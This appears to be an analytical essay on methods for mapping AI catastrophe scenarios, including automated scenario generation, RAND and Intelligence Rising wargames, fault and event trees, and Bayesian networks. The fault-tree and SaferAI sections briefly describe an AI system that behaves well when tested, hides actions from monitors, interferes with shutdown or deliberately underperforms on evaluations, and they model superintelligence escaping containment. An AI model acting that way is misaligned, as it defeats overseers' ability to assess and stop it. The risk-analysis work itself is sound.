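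These replies don't make a smooth decline likely, but history could still reach the same endpoint after a struggle. Suppose permanent disempowerment has a 10% chance if nobody resists, and there is a 60% chance of serious resistance on that path (both figures are invented). If resistance succeeds one time in ten, the risk falls to 9.4%. If it succeeds nine times in ten, the risk falls to 4.6%. So two people who agree on how likely resistance is can still differ by about a factor of two in their estimates of the risk.

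Jedlička acknowledges that he doesn't provide a systematic procedure for building scenarios, but his paper is a good source of nodes that a tree may be missing. After each step of a gradual path, the builder can ask who has just lost something, whether they can organise, and which countries haven't taken the step. A failed revolt needs its own branch, because a government that has built AI forces to suppress a revolt is well equipped for a coup.

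### Scenario writing as automated planning

Polyscene, the software behind Abdelwahed and colleagues' conflict scenarios, generates histories automatically. It adapts automated planning, in which a program searches for a sequence of actions that leads from an initial state to a goal. Polyscene has no goal and instead searches for all the outcomes that it can reach. The builder supplies:

- the initial state, a list of facts that are true at the start;
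- the permitted events, with the facts each one requires and the facts it changes;
- each actor's aims;
- the facts whose final values define an outcome;
- the maximum number of events in a scenario.

The rules exclude stories that make no sense. Each action must further the actor's aims, respond to something another actor did to it, or prepare for a later action that does one of these. An event that nobody chooses, such as an accident, must lead someone to act. Actors can't keep returning to the same situation, and the ending must change something that the organisation using the scenarios cares about.

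In the team's simplified version of the 1973 oil crisis, for example, the oil producers start out united and the region is at peace. Five events are possible: war breaks out, the importing country resupplies its ally, the producers impose an embargo, the producers split, and the importer's economy grows. An embargo requires that the importer has resupplied its ally, and growth requires a split. With a limit of three events, 14 sequences are possible, including one with no events. Ten fail because a war or a split leads to nothing, and two more fail because they leave the importer neither better nor worse off. The remaining two are war followed by resupply and then an embargo, and a split followed by growth.

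### What the 2021 test missed

For the test on six countries, the team gave Polyscene 65 types of event, from public statements to attacks, and set the initial state from a database of news reports. Within the limit of five events, Polyscene found eight outcomes, which together covered all three of the later wars.

Much of this success comes from the starting data. The initial state already classed three of the 15 pairs as hostile and four as tense, and all three wars broke out among those seven. Listing all seven would have caught the same wars with four false alarms. Polyscene had two false alarms, so its only improvement in picking pairs was to rule out two that didn't go to war.

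Its histories were less accurate than its outcomes. In the simplest scenario for war between Iran and the United States, Iran strikes first, but in June 2025 the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites and Iran retaliated. In the scenario for Russia and Ukraine, Russia masses its forces before attacking, as it did, but Ukraine also asks Iran for help, even though the two are hostile in the initial state.

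The five-event limit also excluded some outcomes. Russia's war with Ukraine overlapped with both of Iran's wars, but five events aren't enough to start both it and another war. When the team allowed seven events, the number of outcomes rose to 11, including one that combined the Russia–Ukraine and Iran–US wars.

The shipping test covered the Suez Canal, the Panama Canal, the port of Baltimore and the Strait of Hormuz. An outcome recorded whether the route was closed, whether container ships had diverted, and whether a manufacturer had stopped production.

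| Route | What happened | What Polyscene produced |
|---|---|---|
| Suez | Attacks on ships diverted container traffic from December 2023; several European factories stopped in January 2024 | The diversion, but after a blockage; no stopped factories |
| Panama | Drought cut traffic, and one carrier moved cargo by rail | A diversion, but after a blockage and by sea |
| Baltimore | A ship hit a bridge, closing the port and diverting traffic | The closure and diversion, plus a surge in demand, an inflated order and a surcharge that no source records |
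| Hormuz | None of the generated outcomes by January 2026 | Three outcomes |

Polyscene missed the factory stoppages because the model required at least six earlier events: a disruption, three late deliveries and two withdrawals from stock. Wrong causes also matter, because a canal authority that relied on the Suez scenario might have bought equipment to clear wrecks when ships needed protection from attack.

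Abdelwahed and colleagues have not applied Polyscene to AI catastrophe. Anyone who tried would have to list the permitted events, and that list would be hard to complete for AI. They would also have to add facts about what each actor knows, such as "inspectors have found the site", because the software has no separate place for them. Without such facts, it couldn't distinguish a secret breach from an open one.

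Polyscene also returns only one history per outcome. It would produce the history in which a state takes the lead by breaking an agreement, or the one in which a leading state forces an agreement on everyone else, but not both. To keep both, the builder could specify in the outcome whether the agreement or the lead came first.

### Why detail persuades

Lifland told AXRP that a scenario feels more real than an abstract argument. He thought the blogger Scott Alexander, who rewrote several drafts of *AI 2027* to make them more engaging, had probably contributed a lot to its success. But more engaging prose doesn't make the events more likely, and each specific claim it adds lowers the probability of the whole story.

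Readers often judge a scenario more probable when it includes more events. In a 1983 paper, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described an experiment with professional forecasters. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations the following year. Another estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would be suspended. The second group gave higher estimates, although the suspension alone must be at least as probable as both events together. The invasion supplied a reason for the suspension, which made the suspension easier to imagine.

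The builder needs to keep the probability of a path separate from the probability of its outcome. Lifland recalled giving perhaps a 10% or 20% chance to the particular goals that the AI systems have in *AI 2027*. If the rest of the path had a 5% chance (an invented figure) whatever the goals were, the whole path would have a 0.5% to 1% chance. But systems with other goals might also kill everyone, so the risk of extinction doesn't shrink by the same factor.

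Detail can also be a good reason to raise an estimate of the outcome. Someone who thought a secret AI project was impossible because inspectors would notice its electricity use might reasonably change her mind after reading how a state could hide that use. To find out how much of the effect comes from the writing, the builder can give one group of readers the full story and another a plain list of the events, with the same claims and reasons. If the group that read the story gives higher probabilities, the prose is probably responsible.

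### Steps that only serve the plot

The simplest way to check whether a scenario's ending depends on an event is to delete the event and see whether the ending still follows. *AI 2027* names a specific type of Pentagon contract, which Kokotajlo and Lifland say they chose "for the sake of concreteness". Lifland thinks that once hostile AI systems run everything, people's fate is more or less settled, with or without a biological weapon. Illustrative events like these can stay in the text, but the builder should leave their probabilities out when calculating the risk of the endpoint.

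For decisions, the builder can show readers only what the actor knows at that moment and ask what they would do in the actor's place. If ten readers all say they would report the secret site, the engineer's silence needs a better explanation, such as a colleague's arrest the week before. It helps to include readers who expect a different ending.

Numbers that are convenient for the story need the same scrutiny. OpenBrain's two-month lead makes a pause frightening but possible. The committee could slow down with little risk if the lead were a year, while even the slowdown ending would probably fail if it were a week. The size of the lead is therefore a node with several possible values, and the drama of the October vote depends on the lead being about two months.

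The last check is to count the lucky breaks each path needs. Lifland agreed with his interviewer that humanity gets luckier than it should in several places in the slowdown ending. Catastrophic paths need luck too, but it is easier to overlook because it consists of other people's failures. On State A's path, the inspectors miss the site, the engineer keeps quiet, foreign spies notice nothing, and the AI systems obey their new owners the first time they use them in earnest. If each of these has a 50% chance given the ones before, all four happen about 6% of the time.

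## Role-play exercises as a source of branches

The author of a scenario decides what everyone in it does, including the people trying to prevent the catastrophe. In a tabletop exercise, different people play these parts. They receive a description of a crisis, discuss it under a time limit, and must decide what to do before they know what happens next. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (2019), which describes an early version of the game Intelligence Rising, recommends role play partly because it can identify critical decision points.

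Players can come up with moves that didn't occur to the author. If State A's rivals found its secret site early, an author might have them restart their own AI programmes. But Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) reports that governments in the game Intelligence Rising sometimes use military force when they think they are falling behind, to stop the leader from deploying its most powerful AI. State A's path therefore needs another branch, on which a rival bombs the site.

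### Running an exercise

1. Write the opening situation. It gives the date, the facts that everyone knows, and the event that forces a decision. RAND, where Kahn developed his scenarios, sets its AI games 12 to 18 months ahead and tells players to assume that the rest of the world is much as it is today.
2. Hand out the roles. Each player needs a position, some aims and a list of things they have the power to order. Include the people who could stop the plot, such as the inspectors and the engineer.
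3. Brief the players separately. In a game about State A, its leaders know how far ahead they are, the inspectors have a list of registered chips, and the engineer knows only that the site exists.
4. Play in rounds. Each round stands for a fixed period, such as a week or three months. Players confer, bargain and hand in their decisions before it ends.
5. Adjudicate. The facilitator works out what the decisions lead to, using written rules, dice or judgement, and describes the new situation.
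6. Debrief. Ask the players what they thought was going on, what else they considered and what they regret. RAND's facilitators ask players to reassess their first decisions, and in some sessions also ask what could have prevented the crisis.

### From decisions to nodes

A note that "State B told the inspectors" records one branch and loses the node. The notetaker also has to capture what else B might have done and why it didn't. An entry for the game about State A might look like this (the details are invented):

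| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | What does State B do when a satellite picture suggests that A has an undeclared data centre? |
| What B knew | How much power the site uses, but not what it is for |
| Options discussed | Confront A in private; tell the inspectors; restart B's own programme; bomb the site |
| Choice | Tell the inspectors |
| Reason | B might be wrong, and an inspection can be called off |
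| What would have changed it | Proof that AI was doing most of the research there, in which case B would have bombed it |

Options that players seriously considered can become branches too, because another group might choose them. The last row also helps to order the tree. B's decision depends on what it knows about the work at the site, so the node for B discovering that work has to come first.

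The source of each answer is worth recording. A player chose to tell the inspectors, but the opening situation supplied the satellite picture, and the facilitator may have ruled that the inspectors got in. Only the player's choice is evidence of how people in B's position might behave.

### RAND's "Day After" games

RAND runs a series of AI games called Infinite Potential. RAND's Rich Girven says the team had held 52 sessions on nine scenarios by the time it began to publish the results. The players included policymakers, researchers, technologists and industry leaders. In the "Day After" format, 10 to 16 people spend two hours, split into two turns, on a crisis that has already begun. In many of the games, they play members of the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the senior officials who advise the president on a crisis. An expert briefs them, their fictional staffs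 offer courses of action, and the facilitator leads the discussion as National Security Advisor.

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four role-play sessions that began in spring 2025. In the first turn, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. In the second, a week later, the players learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack, have spread around the world and are taking over factories.

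The response that players favoured depended on whom they blamed:

| Suspected attacker | Response | China's part in it |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and move to preempt China elsewhere, for instance in the Taiwan Strait | Enemy |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Desirable member |
| Rogue AI | Lock down networks before the agents spread | Essential partner |
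| Unknown | Harden critical infrastructure and military communications, and isolate suspect data centres | None needed |

A government can't easily mobilise against China while asking for its help in locking down networks. The tree therefore needs separate nodes for who carried out the attack and whom the government blames in the first week. On one particularly dangerous path, AI agents attack, Washington blames Beijing, and the agents spread while the two countries prepare for war.

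Players in all four sessions wanted a faster way to identify the attacker. This is weak evidence that attribution would be the main problem in a real attack, because the designers withheld the attacker's identity throughout the first turn. The conflict between the responses is a more useful finding, though the options the fictional staffs offered may have influenced it.

The published counts add up to 50 players, of whom 17 were current or former government officials and 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. Eleven of the officials played in the same session. Another session had one official and 11 analysts, nine of them junior, so its decisions mostly show what analysts think a government would do.

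### What recurred in the larger sets of games

A later RAND report on loss of control covers 26 games from June 2025 to February 2026. Each game used one of five scenarios. Two were about energy, in Europe and on the Korean Peninsula, and the other three were called Cyber Surprise, Remote Control, and Business and Civil Society. The report collects what players thought governments and other institutions would need in a period when social legitimacy, economic stability and technical control might collapse. A tree with a node only for technical control would leave out social legitimacy and economic stability, which could determine whether anyone still obeys an order to shut a system down.

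In the "Day After" games, notetakers record the issues players argue about, the capabilities they wish they had, and the "playbooks", or response plans, they want ready in advance. Analysts then compare the notes from different sessions. A tree builder can treat an issue as a possible node, a missing capability as a possible precondition for a branch, and a playbook as a possible branch.

In several scenarios, the government can't find out for itself what is happening. In Two Moonshots, China announces a $200 billion project to build artificial general intelligence within a year, and an American company claims to have built it already. Girven reports that players in six sessions saw a need for credible technical verification. Players in the Robot Insurgency games noted that most AI talent works for private companies, and that the government would need information from the owners of the affected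 networks. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* covers seven games about a Chinese influence campaign that escalates to attacks on AI infrastructure. Players struggled to tell protest, foreign influence and sabotage apart in time to respond.

A good early node is therefore whether the government can test a leading AI system without relying on its developer. But the agreement between the games is weaker evidence than it seems, because the same institute wrote all the scenarios and most begin with confusing news.

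### What players said about powerful companies

RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* is also based on 26 games, held between April 2025 and May 2026. The players included former officials, business and civil-society leaders, and researchers from the United States, Europe and Asia. They repeatedly warned that a few companies that controlled transformative AI could resist oversight, capture political processes and concentrate enough wealth to destabilise democracies. The two sets of 26 games may share some sessions, because both include Business and Civil Society games and their dates overlap.

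The interviews in the conditional-trees study produced few premises about entrenched power, and these concerns help fill that gap. They suggest at least three nodes. Does the company comply when the government demands access to its systems? If it refuses, do officials who depend on those systems enforce the demand? If they don't, can voters or courts still reverse the result?

A worry voiced in a discussion is weaker evidence than a decision. To find out how a company might respond to such a demand, someone has to play the company and have something to lose by complying.

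RAND used an internal AI tool to combine the notes from these games and reviewed the result for accuracy and completeness. A report on preparedness needs recurring themes, but a tree builder should ask for the original notes, because the most valuable branch may be something one player tried once.

### Games between rivals

Intelligence Rising typically has four teams, with some players representing governments such as those of the United States and China and others representing AI developers. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws on the experience of facilitators who oversaw 43 games in four years. According to Axios, the game's developers found that companies generally end up racing one another. The companies stress safety to governments but often give it low priority internally. A game in which everyone sits on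 the same government committee could hardly have revealed this. A tree should have separate nodes for what a company tells the government about safety and what it actually does.

The evidence comes from the people who ran the games, which weakens it. A facilitator who expects a race may notice races more readily, or make rulings that encourage them.

In an exercise from the AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, one player takes the role of the AI system itself, while others play AI companies, governments and the safety community. In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, Adler describes playing the AI in half-hour rounds. Each round represented a few months, during which the AI's abilities grew. He began by rolling dice, because the AI's goals are chosen at random and can be aligned, misaligned or a mixture of the two.

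Adler points out that a real superintelligence would probably make better plans than he could, so the exercise may underestimate what such a system could do. The facilitator can compensate by letting the AI's plans succeed more easily, but then the ending depends on how much help the facilitator thinks the AI should get.

### Why a tally of endings is not a probability

Suppose AI takes over in 12 of 20 games. It would be a mistake to write 60% on a branch. If the dice give the AI misaligned goals two times in three, and a misaligned AI wins 90% of its games, then 60% is what the organisers should expect. If they change the dice so that misaligned goals come up one time in three, the expected figure falls to 30%, even if every player behaves exactly as before. (All these numbers are invented.)

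A tally also leaves out the chance that the opening situation ever arises. Robot Insurgency begins with a successful attack, so its sessions could at best show how often officials would respond in a certain way if such an attack happened. Even that would require players who resemble the officials and who behave as they would if lives were at stake. A small number of sessions also makes the estimate imprecise. If players choose the same response in three of four sessions, and we treat the sessions as a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the underlying rate runs from 19% to 99%.

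Girven says the aim of RAND's games is preparedness, not prediction, and the games do support conclusions about preparedness. For example, players in the Robot Insurgency sessions doubted that the United States could shut down its robots, vehicles and other computer-controlled machinery on a large scale. Their doubt is worth following up even if the attack in the scenario is very unlikely. The players could be wrong, but an analyst can ask the agencies responsible whether they have a plan.

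### Changing the opening and the facilitator

Two sessions of the AI Futures Project's exercise suggest that the starting conditions may matter a lot. In one, the US government was much more competent and worried about AI than most people expect. It led an international pause, and the humans won easily. In the other, China was the competent and worried government, but it had less leverage, and the AIs won easily. A builder might therefore decide to branch on which government takes the danger seriously, not just on whether one does. But the AI's goals were also drawn separately for each session, so luck could explain some or all of the difference.

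Random assignment can separate these explanations. *Algorithmic Stability* describes crisis games that the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, ran as a randomised trial in early 2023. The players had at least ten years' experience in national security, and the games differed in how much the players knew about a rival power's use of AI. RAND's four Robot Insurgency sessions weren't a randomised trial, because the designers made small changes between them to sharpen the discussion.

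The same design could test the finding about attribution. Half the groups would start without knowing who carried out the attack, and the other half would be told at the start that AI agents did it. If the second half still put attribution near the top of their list, the finding wouldn't depend on the attacker being unknown.

A handful of sessions can detect only very large effects. Suppose four groups play each of two openings, and all four choose to cooperate with China after one opening but none do after the other. If the opening made no difference, a split at least that extreme would happen by chance about 3% of the time. If one group also cooperates after the second opening, the figure rises to 14%.

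The builder can also vary the players. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports on "Day After" exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France, where senior officials played cabinet members. If officials from different countries face the same crisis and make different choices, the tree needs to specify which government is deciding.

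Testing the facilitator is easier, because it doesn't require more players. The builder can give the same written decisions to three facilitators and ask each what happens next. Suppose one rules that bombing State A's site ends the project, another that A has a second site, and the third that A retaliates. The tree should then include all three results as branches, even though the players saw only one. Such disagreements are likely when players try something unusual, because the facilitator has to improvise a ruling.

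In RAND's "Day After" games, the designers write the second turn in advance, which avoids improvised rulings. In Robot Insurgency, the AI agents have spread by the second week regardless of what the players did in the first, so the sessions can't show whether an early shutdown would have stopped them. The designers could write an alternative second turn in which the shutdown works, and see what the players do about the hospitals and water systems they switched off.

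## Fault trees, event trees and causal networks

Interviews, tables of parameters and role-play exercises can produce more branches than a builder can sensibly draw in one diagram. Many branches also matter only in combination with others. For example, a broken shutdown switch does no harm until someone needs to switch a system off.

Engineers who assess nuclear power stations use two standard diagrams to show how failures combine. An event tree works forwards from an initiating event, such as a burst pipe, and branches at each safety system according to whether it works. A fault tree works backwards from the accident to the combinations of failures that could cause it. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces the first large-scale use of both to the US Reactor Safety Study of 1975.

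### One accident drawn both ways

Suppose a developer has trained a dangerous AI system and relies on four safeguards to contain it (the example is invented).

| Safeguard | What its failure means | Probability of failure |
|---|---|---|
| A: tests | Tests before release miss the danger | 0.30 |
| B: monitoring | Monitoring after release misses it | 0.20 |
| C: shutdown | Data centres can't cut the system off in an emergency | 0.10 |
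| D: security | Thieves steal a copy and run it themselves | 0.05 |

The outcome at the top of a fault tree is called the "top event". Here, the top event is that the system is running and nobody can stop it. This happens if the tests, the monitoring and the shutdown all fail. It also happens if thieves steal a copy of the system, which bypasses the tests and the monitoring, and the shutdown fails.

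A fault tree connects causes with logic gates. An AND gate requires all of its inputs to occur, while an OR gate requires at least one. In this tree, an OR gate under the top event joins two AND gates, one with inputs A, B and C, and the other with inputs C and D.

A minimal cut set is a combination of failures that is enough to cause the top event, but would not be if any one of them were removed. This tree has two, {A, B, C} and {C, D}. All four failures together would also cause the top event, but they aren't a minimal cut set because C and D are enough without A and B.

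If the safeguards fail independently, {A, B, C} has a probability of 0.30 × 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.006, and {C, D} has a probability of 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.005. Adding the two counts the case where all four safeguards fail twice, so we subtract its probability once:

P(top event) = 0.006 + 0.005 − 0.0003 = 0.0107

The event tree for the same accident starts when the developer finishes training the system.

| Path | Calculation | Probability | Outcome |
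|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen, shutdown fails | 0.05 × 0.10 | 0.0050 | Nobody can stop it |
| Stolen, shutdown works | 0.05 × 0.90 | 0.0450 | Stopped |
| Not stolen, tests catch the danger | 0.95 × 0.70 | 0.6650 | Never released |
| Not stolen, tests miss it, monitoring catches it | 0.95 × 0.30 × 0.80 | 0.2280 | Withdrawn |
| Not stolen, both miss it, shutdown works | 0.95 × 0.30 × 0.20 × 0.90 | 0.0513 | Stopped |
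| Not stolen, both miss it, shutdown fails | 0.95 × 0.30 × 0.20 × 0.10 | 0.0057 | Nobody can stop it |

The probabilities of the two bad paths again add up to 0.0107. This time no overlap has to be subtracted, because the paths of an event tree exclude one another. The event tree also shows the near misses, the 9.6% of cases in which only the shutdown prevents the top event.

A scenario tree is an event tree in which some branches are people's decisions. Unlike a fault tree, it shows the order of events and the outcomes short of catastrophe. A fault tree makes it easier to check whether the builder has listed every way of reaching a particular outcome.

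Analysts often use fault trees and event trees together. They typically draw an event tree for the sequence of events, then use fault trees to work out how likely each safety system in it is to fail, according to *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025). A "bow-tie" diagram puts a fault tree to the left of a critical event and an event tree to the right. In one of the paper's examples, the critical event is that people lose effective control of a powerful AI agent. Measures that might prevent this, such as limits on the agent's computing power, go on the left, and measures that might limit the damage, such as an international shutdown plan, go on the right.

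### A safeguard in every cut set, and a cause behind several

The shutdown, C, is in both minimal cut sets, so the top event can't happen while the shutdown works. Halving C's probability of failure halves the total risk, from 1.07% to 0.54%. Halving the probability of failure of either the tests or the monitoring reduces the risk only to 0.79%, and doing the same for security reduces it to 0.84%. If an engineer disables the shutdown for maintenance, the risk rises tenfold, to 10.7%.

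These figures depend on the failures being independent. Suppose the same contractor maintains the security software and the shutdown system, and there is a 2% chance that an intruder breaks into the contractor's network and disables both. Suppose also that the overall failure rates stay at 5% for security and 10% for the shutdown system, because they already included the intrusion. The probability of the top event rises to 2.7%, about two and a half times the earlier figure. An inspector who tested each safeguard separately would measure the same failure rates as before and might never notice the increase.

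The intrusion is now a minimal cut set by itself, because it is enough to cause the top event. Finding such common causes is often more useful than refining the probability of any single failure. With AI, the dangerous system may itself be the common cause. A system that recognises when people are testing it could behave well in the tests, hide its actions from the monitors and interfere with the shutdown.

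### Barrett and Baum's superintelligence model

An early fault tree for AI catastrophe comes from Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*. Its top event is a global catastrophe caused by a superintelligence, an AI significantly more intelligent than people in all respects. People first build a "seed AI" that can improve itself. It then improves until it is superintelligent, a process known as takeoff, and gains enough of an advantage to dominate the world. Six conditions must all hold for this to end in catastrophe:

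- Self-improvement can produce a superintelligence.
- People build a seed AI.
- Containment fails, so the superintelligence gains its advantage.
- People try to make its goals safe and fail, or never try.
- The AI doesn't make its own goals safe.
- Nothing deters it from acting on unsafe goals.

An AND gate joins the six, so preventing any one of them would prevent the catastrophe. Barrett and Baum combine the fault tree with an influence diagram, which adds decisions, with arrows to the events they affect. For instance, boards that review risky research could stop someone from building a seed AI, and a second AI could help contain the first. But people can't change whether superintelligence is possible, and Barrett and Baum cite an argument by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that nobody could deter an AI with such an advantage.

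The choice of gate in the lower layers can greatly change the result. Developers could build four kinds of safety measure into the seed AI: safe goals, goals that stay stable, openness to training, and anything else that helps. They could also take measures during takeoff. Nobody knew whether one measure would be enough or all would be necessary, so Barrett and Baum labelled two of the gates "AND/OR?". Suppose the four built-in measures and the takeoff measures, counted as one, each have an independent 50% chance of failing. If any one measure is enough, the chance of unsafe goals is 3%. If all five are necessary, it is 97%. Barrett and Baum suggest running the model with each combination of gates, perhaps assigning each a probability.

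Their account of containment is inconsistent on the same point. They write in one sentence that containment fails if either the limits on takeoff or the later restraints fail, but imply in the next that both must fail. If each independently has a 50% chance of failing, the probability that containment fails is 75% on the first reading and 25% on the second. Reading each gate aloud as a sentence is an easy way to catch this kind of mistake.

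The paper gives no probabilities, because rigorous estimates would have required much more research. It also assumes, for the sake of analysis, that losing control to a superintelligence is not in itself a catastrophe. Anyone who counts that loss as permanent disempowerment can drop the last three conditions. If each condition has a 50% chance given the ones before it, dropping them raises the probability of the top event from 1.6% to 12.5%. The model also leaves out gradual disempowerment, which doesn't require a superintelligence to seize anything.

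Another difficulty is that the speed of takeoff affects two of the six conditions. A fast takeoff leaves people no time to contain the AI or train it towards safer goals. The tree puts containment and goals in separate halves, so multiplying their probabilities as if they were independent would underestimate the risk.

### MTAIR's linked hypotheses

The MTAIR project set out to map links of this kind. According to its summary report, *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022), the team started from Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah's diagram of some of the main disagreements about AI risk. They extended it by reviewing the literature and talking with experts, and built a first version in software that can take probability estimates.

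Barrett and Baum's tree leads to one top event, whereas MTAIR's main outputs are several failure modes. *Modeling failure modes of high level machine intelligence*, a post from the project, explains that analysts need these outputs to see how the upstream parts of the model affect the risks. Those parts include the emergence of mesa-optimisers (trained systems with their own goals) and the prospects of various safety research programmes. A user who becomes more optimistic about one programme can raise the estimate of its prospects and see which failure modes become less likely.

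*Context and Theoretical Foundations* reports that the team's software demonstration also combined an "inside view" of the risk, reasoned from causes, with an "outside view", which usually draws on comparable cases. The inside view was Carlsmith's chain of premises, which gives about 5%. If the outside view were 1% (an invented figure), equal weights would give about 3%, while a weight of 90% on the outside view would give about 1.4%. The choice of weights can therefore change the result as much as any premise in the chain.

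When the parameters are linked, a correction in one place carries through to every output, but so does an error. Convergence Analysis doubts large diagrams because so much preliminary work has to be right, and that concern seems fair here. The builder can limit the damage by linking two parameters only when she can explain how one affects the other.

### Why a shared cause calls for a Bayesian network

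A Bayesian network is a diagram in which each node is an uncertain fact and each arrow shows a direct influence. Each node has a table that gives its probabilities for every combination of values of the nodes that point to it. A cause that affects several branches appears once, with an arrow to each.

Invented numbers for the speed of takeoff show why this matters:

| | Fast takeoff (50% likely) | Slow takeoff (50% likely) | Overall |
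|---|---|---|---|
| Containment fails | 90% | 30% | 60% |
| Attempts to make goals safe fail | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| Both fail | 72% | 6% | 39% |

Within each column, the two failures are independent, so the last row is the product of the two above it. Multiplying the overall figures instead would give 30%, below the correct 39%.

Analysts can also use the network to reason from effects to causes. Learning that containment has failed raises the probability of a fast takeoff from 50% to 75%. That in turn raises the probability of a failure to make the goals safe from 50% to 65%, although neither failure causes the other.

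A scenario tree can represent the same facts by putting takeoff first and drawing the other two nodes on both branches. This works well for one shared cause but soon becomes unmanageable as more are added. A full tree of ten yes-or-no questions has 1,024 paths and needs 1,023 probabilities. A network of ten yes-or-no nodes, each with at most two direct causes, needs no more than 40.

That saving disappears if many causes point to the same node, since a node with ten yes-or-no causes needs 1,024 probabilities of its own. The arrows also can't form a loop. In MTAIR's example, hardware progress depends on whether AI has accelerated the economy. Better hardware also leads to better AI, so this dependency is part of a loop. The builder can break the loop by giving each node a date, so that AI in 2028 affects the economy in 2030, which affects hardware in 2032. Jackson and colleagues consider this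 technically feasible, but warn that it adds many parameters to estimate.

### SaferAI's method

SaferAI, a research organisation, published one of the most detailed current methods in December 2025. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, set out six steps (this is Steve Barrett, not the co-author of the superintelligence model):

1. Choose representative scenarios, each with an attacker, a target and a type of attack. Their categories for cyberattacks give 560 combinations, which they narrow down by looking at past attacks, plausibility and the ways AI could help.
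2. Divide each scenario into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the steps that must succeed, and the damage from a successful attack.
3. Estimate these quantities for attackers who make little or no use of AI.
4. Choose evidence about AI systems that bears on each quantity, at present mostly benchmark scores.
5. Ask experts how the quantities would change if attackers had an AI system capable of particular benchmark tasks.
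6. Combine the estimates into a range for the total harm in a year.

Suppose ten criminal groups each attempt 20 attacks a year, 5% succeed, and each success costs $2 million. The expected damage is 10 × 20 × 0.05 × $2 million, or $20 million a year. With AI, there might be 15 groups making 40 attempts each, with an 8% success rate and $2.5 million in damage per success. The total is then $120 million. No single factor has more than doubled, but together they multiply the damage by six. (These numbers are invented; the next section deals with how to obtain real ones.)

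Murray and colleagues arrange the steps of an attack as small fault and event trees inside a Bayesian network. They add a CHOICE gate for mutually exclusive options. Suppose a data thief has one method with a 30% chance of success and another with a 20% chance. If she can try both independently, an ordinary OR gate gives her a 44% chance (1 − 0.70 × 0.80). If trying one would expose her and rule out the other, her chance is at most 30%. The distinction matters in any scenario tree with decisions, because one decision can rule out another. For example, a government that has bombed a secret data centre can't then negotiate about it quietly.

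When one cause affects several steps, such as the attacker's skill, the builder can add it to the network as a shared parent node. But Murray and colleagues still leave out some links, such as the one between the success rate and the number of attackers, although more criminals would presumably attempt an attack if it became easier. They also leave out the "leak", the probability that an attack succeeds in a way nobody has listed. They acknowledge both simplifications.

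Their estimates rely on tests of what AI systems can do. If the testers don't try hard enough, or a system deliberately underperforms, every quantity estimated from those tests could be too low at once. They expect that if they added this common cause to the network, it would dominate all the other parameters.

### Probabilistic risk assessment for AI

While SaferAI starts from chosen attacks, Wisakanto and colleagues' *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) starts from the AI system. As Jackson and colleagues describe the method, assessors go through the system's capabilities, its knowledge of particular fields, what its surroundings allow it to do, and the parts of society it could affect. For each, they consider how both competence and incompetence could cause harm. They trace consequences forwards from the system, much as in an event tree, and causes backwards from the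 harm, much as in a fault tree.

The results are broad bands rather than exact probabilities. Touzet and colleagues report six levels of severity, from "marginal" to "globally catastrophic", and likelihood levels from 0 to 8, which together place each scenario at one of ten risk levels. Broad bands suit events with no track record, but they can hide large differences. For instance, two scenarios in a band that runs from 1% to 10% could differ tenfold in probability.

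Under this method, one can estimate likelihood by multiplying three probabilities: that a capability exists, that someone misuses it if it does, and that harm follows if they do. This fits a terrorist with a chatbot better than an AI system that acts on its own, unless "misuse" is defined very broadly. Murray and colleagues also think the method generates scenarios systematically but may produce an overwhelming number of them. A tree builder might use it to search for missing hazards, then draw only the ones that could lead to an endpoint.

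### The 2026 workshop's comparison

A September 2026 paper by Jackson and colleagues draws on a workshop with 22 experts. It compares SaferAI's method with a Bayesian network that some of the same authors had proposed for setting limits on AI-enabled cyber threats.

| | Scenario-based estimation | Bayesian network for setting limits |
|---|---|---|
| Starts from | One attacker, target and type of attack | The factors that jointly determine whether a threat crosses a limit |
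| Main result | A range for the harm in a year | The probability that the risk exceeds the limit |
| Useful for | Finding the step where a defence would help most | Deciding when to require an audit or a pause |
| Main weakness | May leave out other scenarios | Needs large probability tables and can't represent loops |

The two methods differ less than their names suggest, since SaferAI also uses a Bayesian network to combine its estimates. Developers of both methods helped write the comparison, and they did not run the two on the same attack to see whether the results agreed.

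The workshop participants largely agreed that the field needs several models rather than one. Two models may give very different figures for annual damage but rank three defences in the same order, and a government choosing between the defences mainly needs the ranking. If the rankings differ, the modellers can look for the assumption that causes the difference. But agreement is weaker evidence if both models share an assumption, and Jackson and colleagues say that most current models assume independence. They think this is rarely justified, because an AI system that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at helping that software avoid detection.

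Some participants also doubted that more detail would help while the data are so poor. A model with ten parameters has 45 pairwise correlations to estimate, compared with 10 for a model with five. The larger model can look more precise even though its builders had to guess most of these correlations.

### Why extinction mostly lies beyond these methods

These methods were not built mainly to analyze extinction. Murray and colleagues have tested theirs in depth only on cyberattacks, measuring harm in dollars over one year. They think it could also work for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, harmful manipulation, and loss of control, but they make no such claim for diffuse harms that build up over time. The workshop paper covers cyberattacks, the same kinds of weapons, and some forms of loss of control. Wisakanto and colleagues' scale does reach global catastrophe, but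 giving a scenario a severity level does not explain why nobody would survive it.

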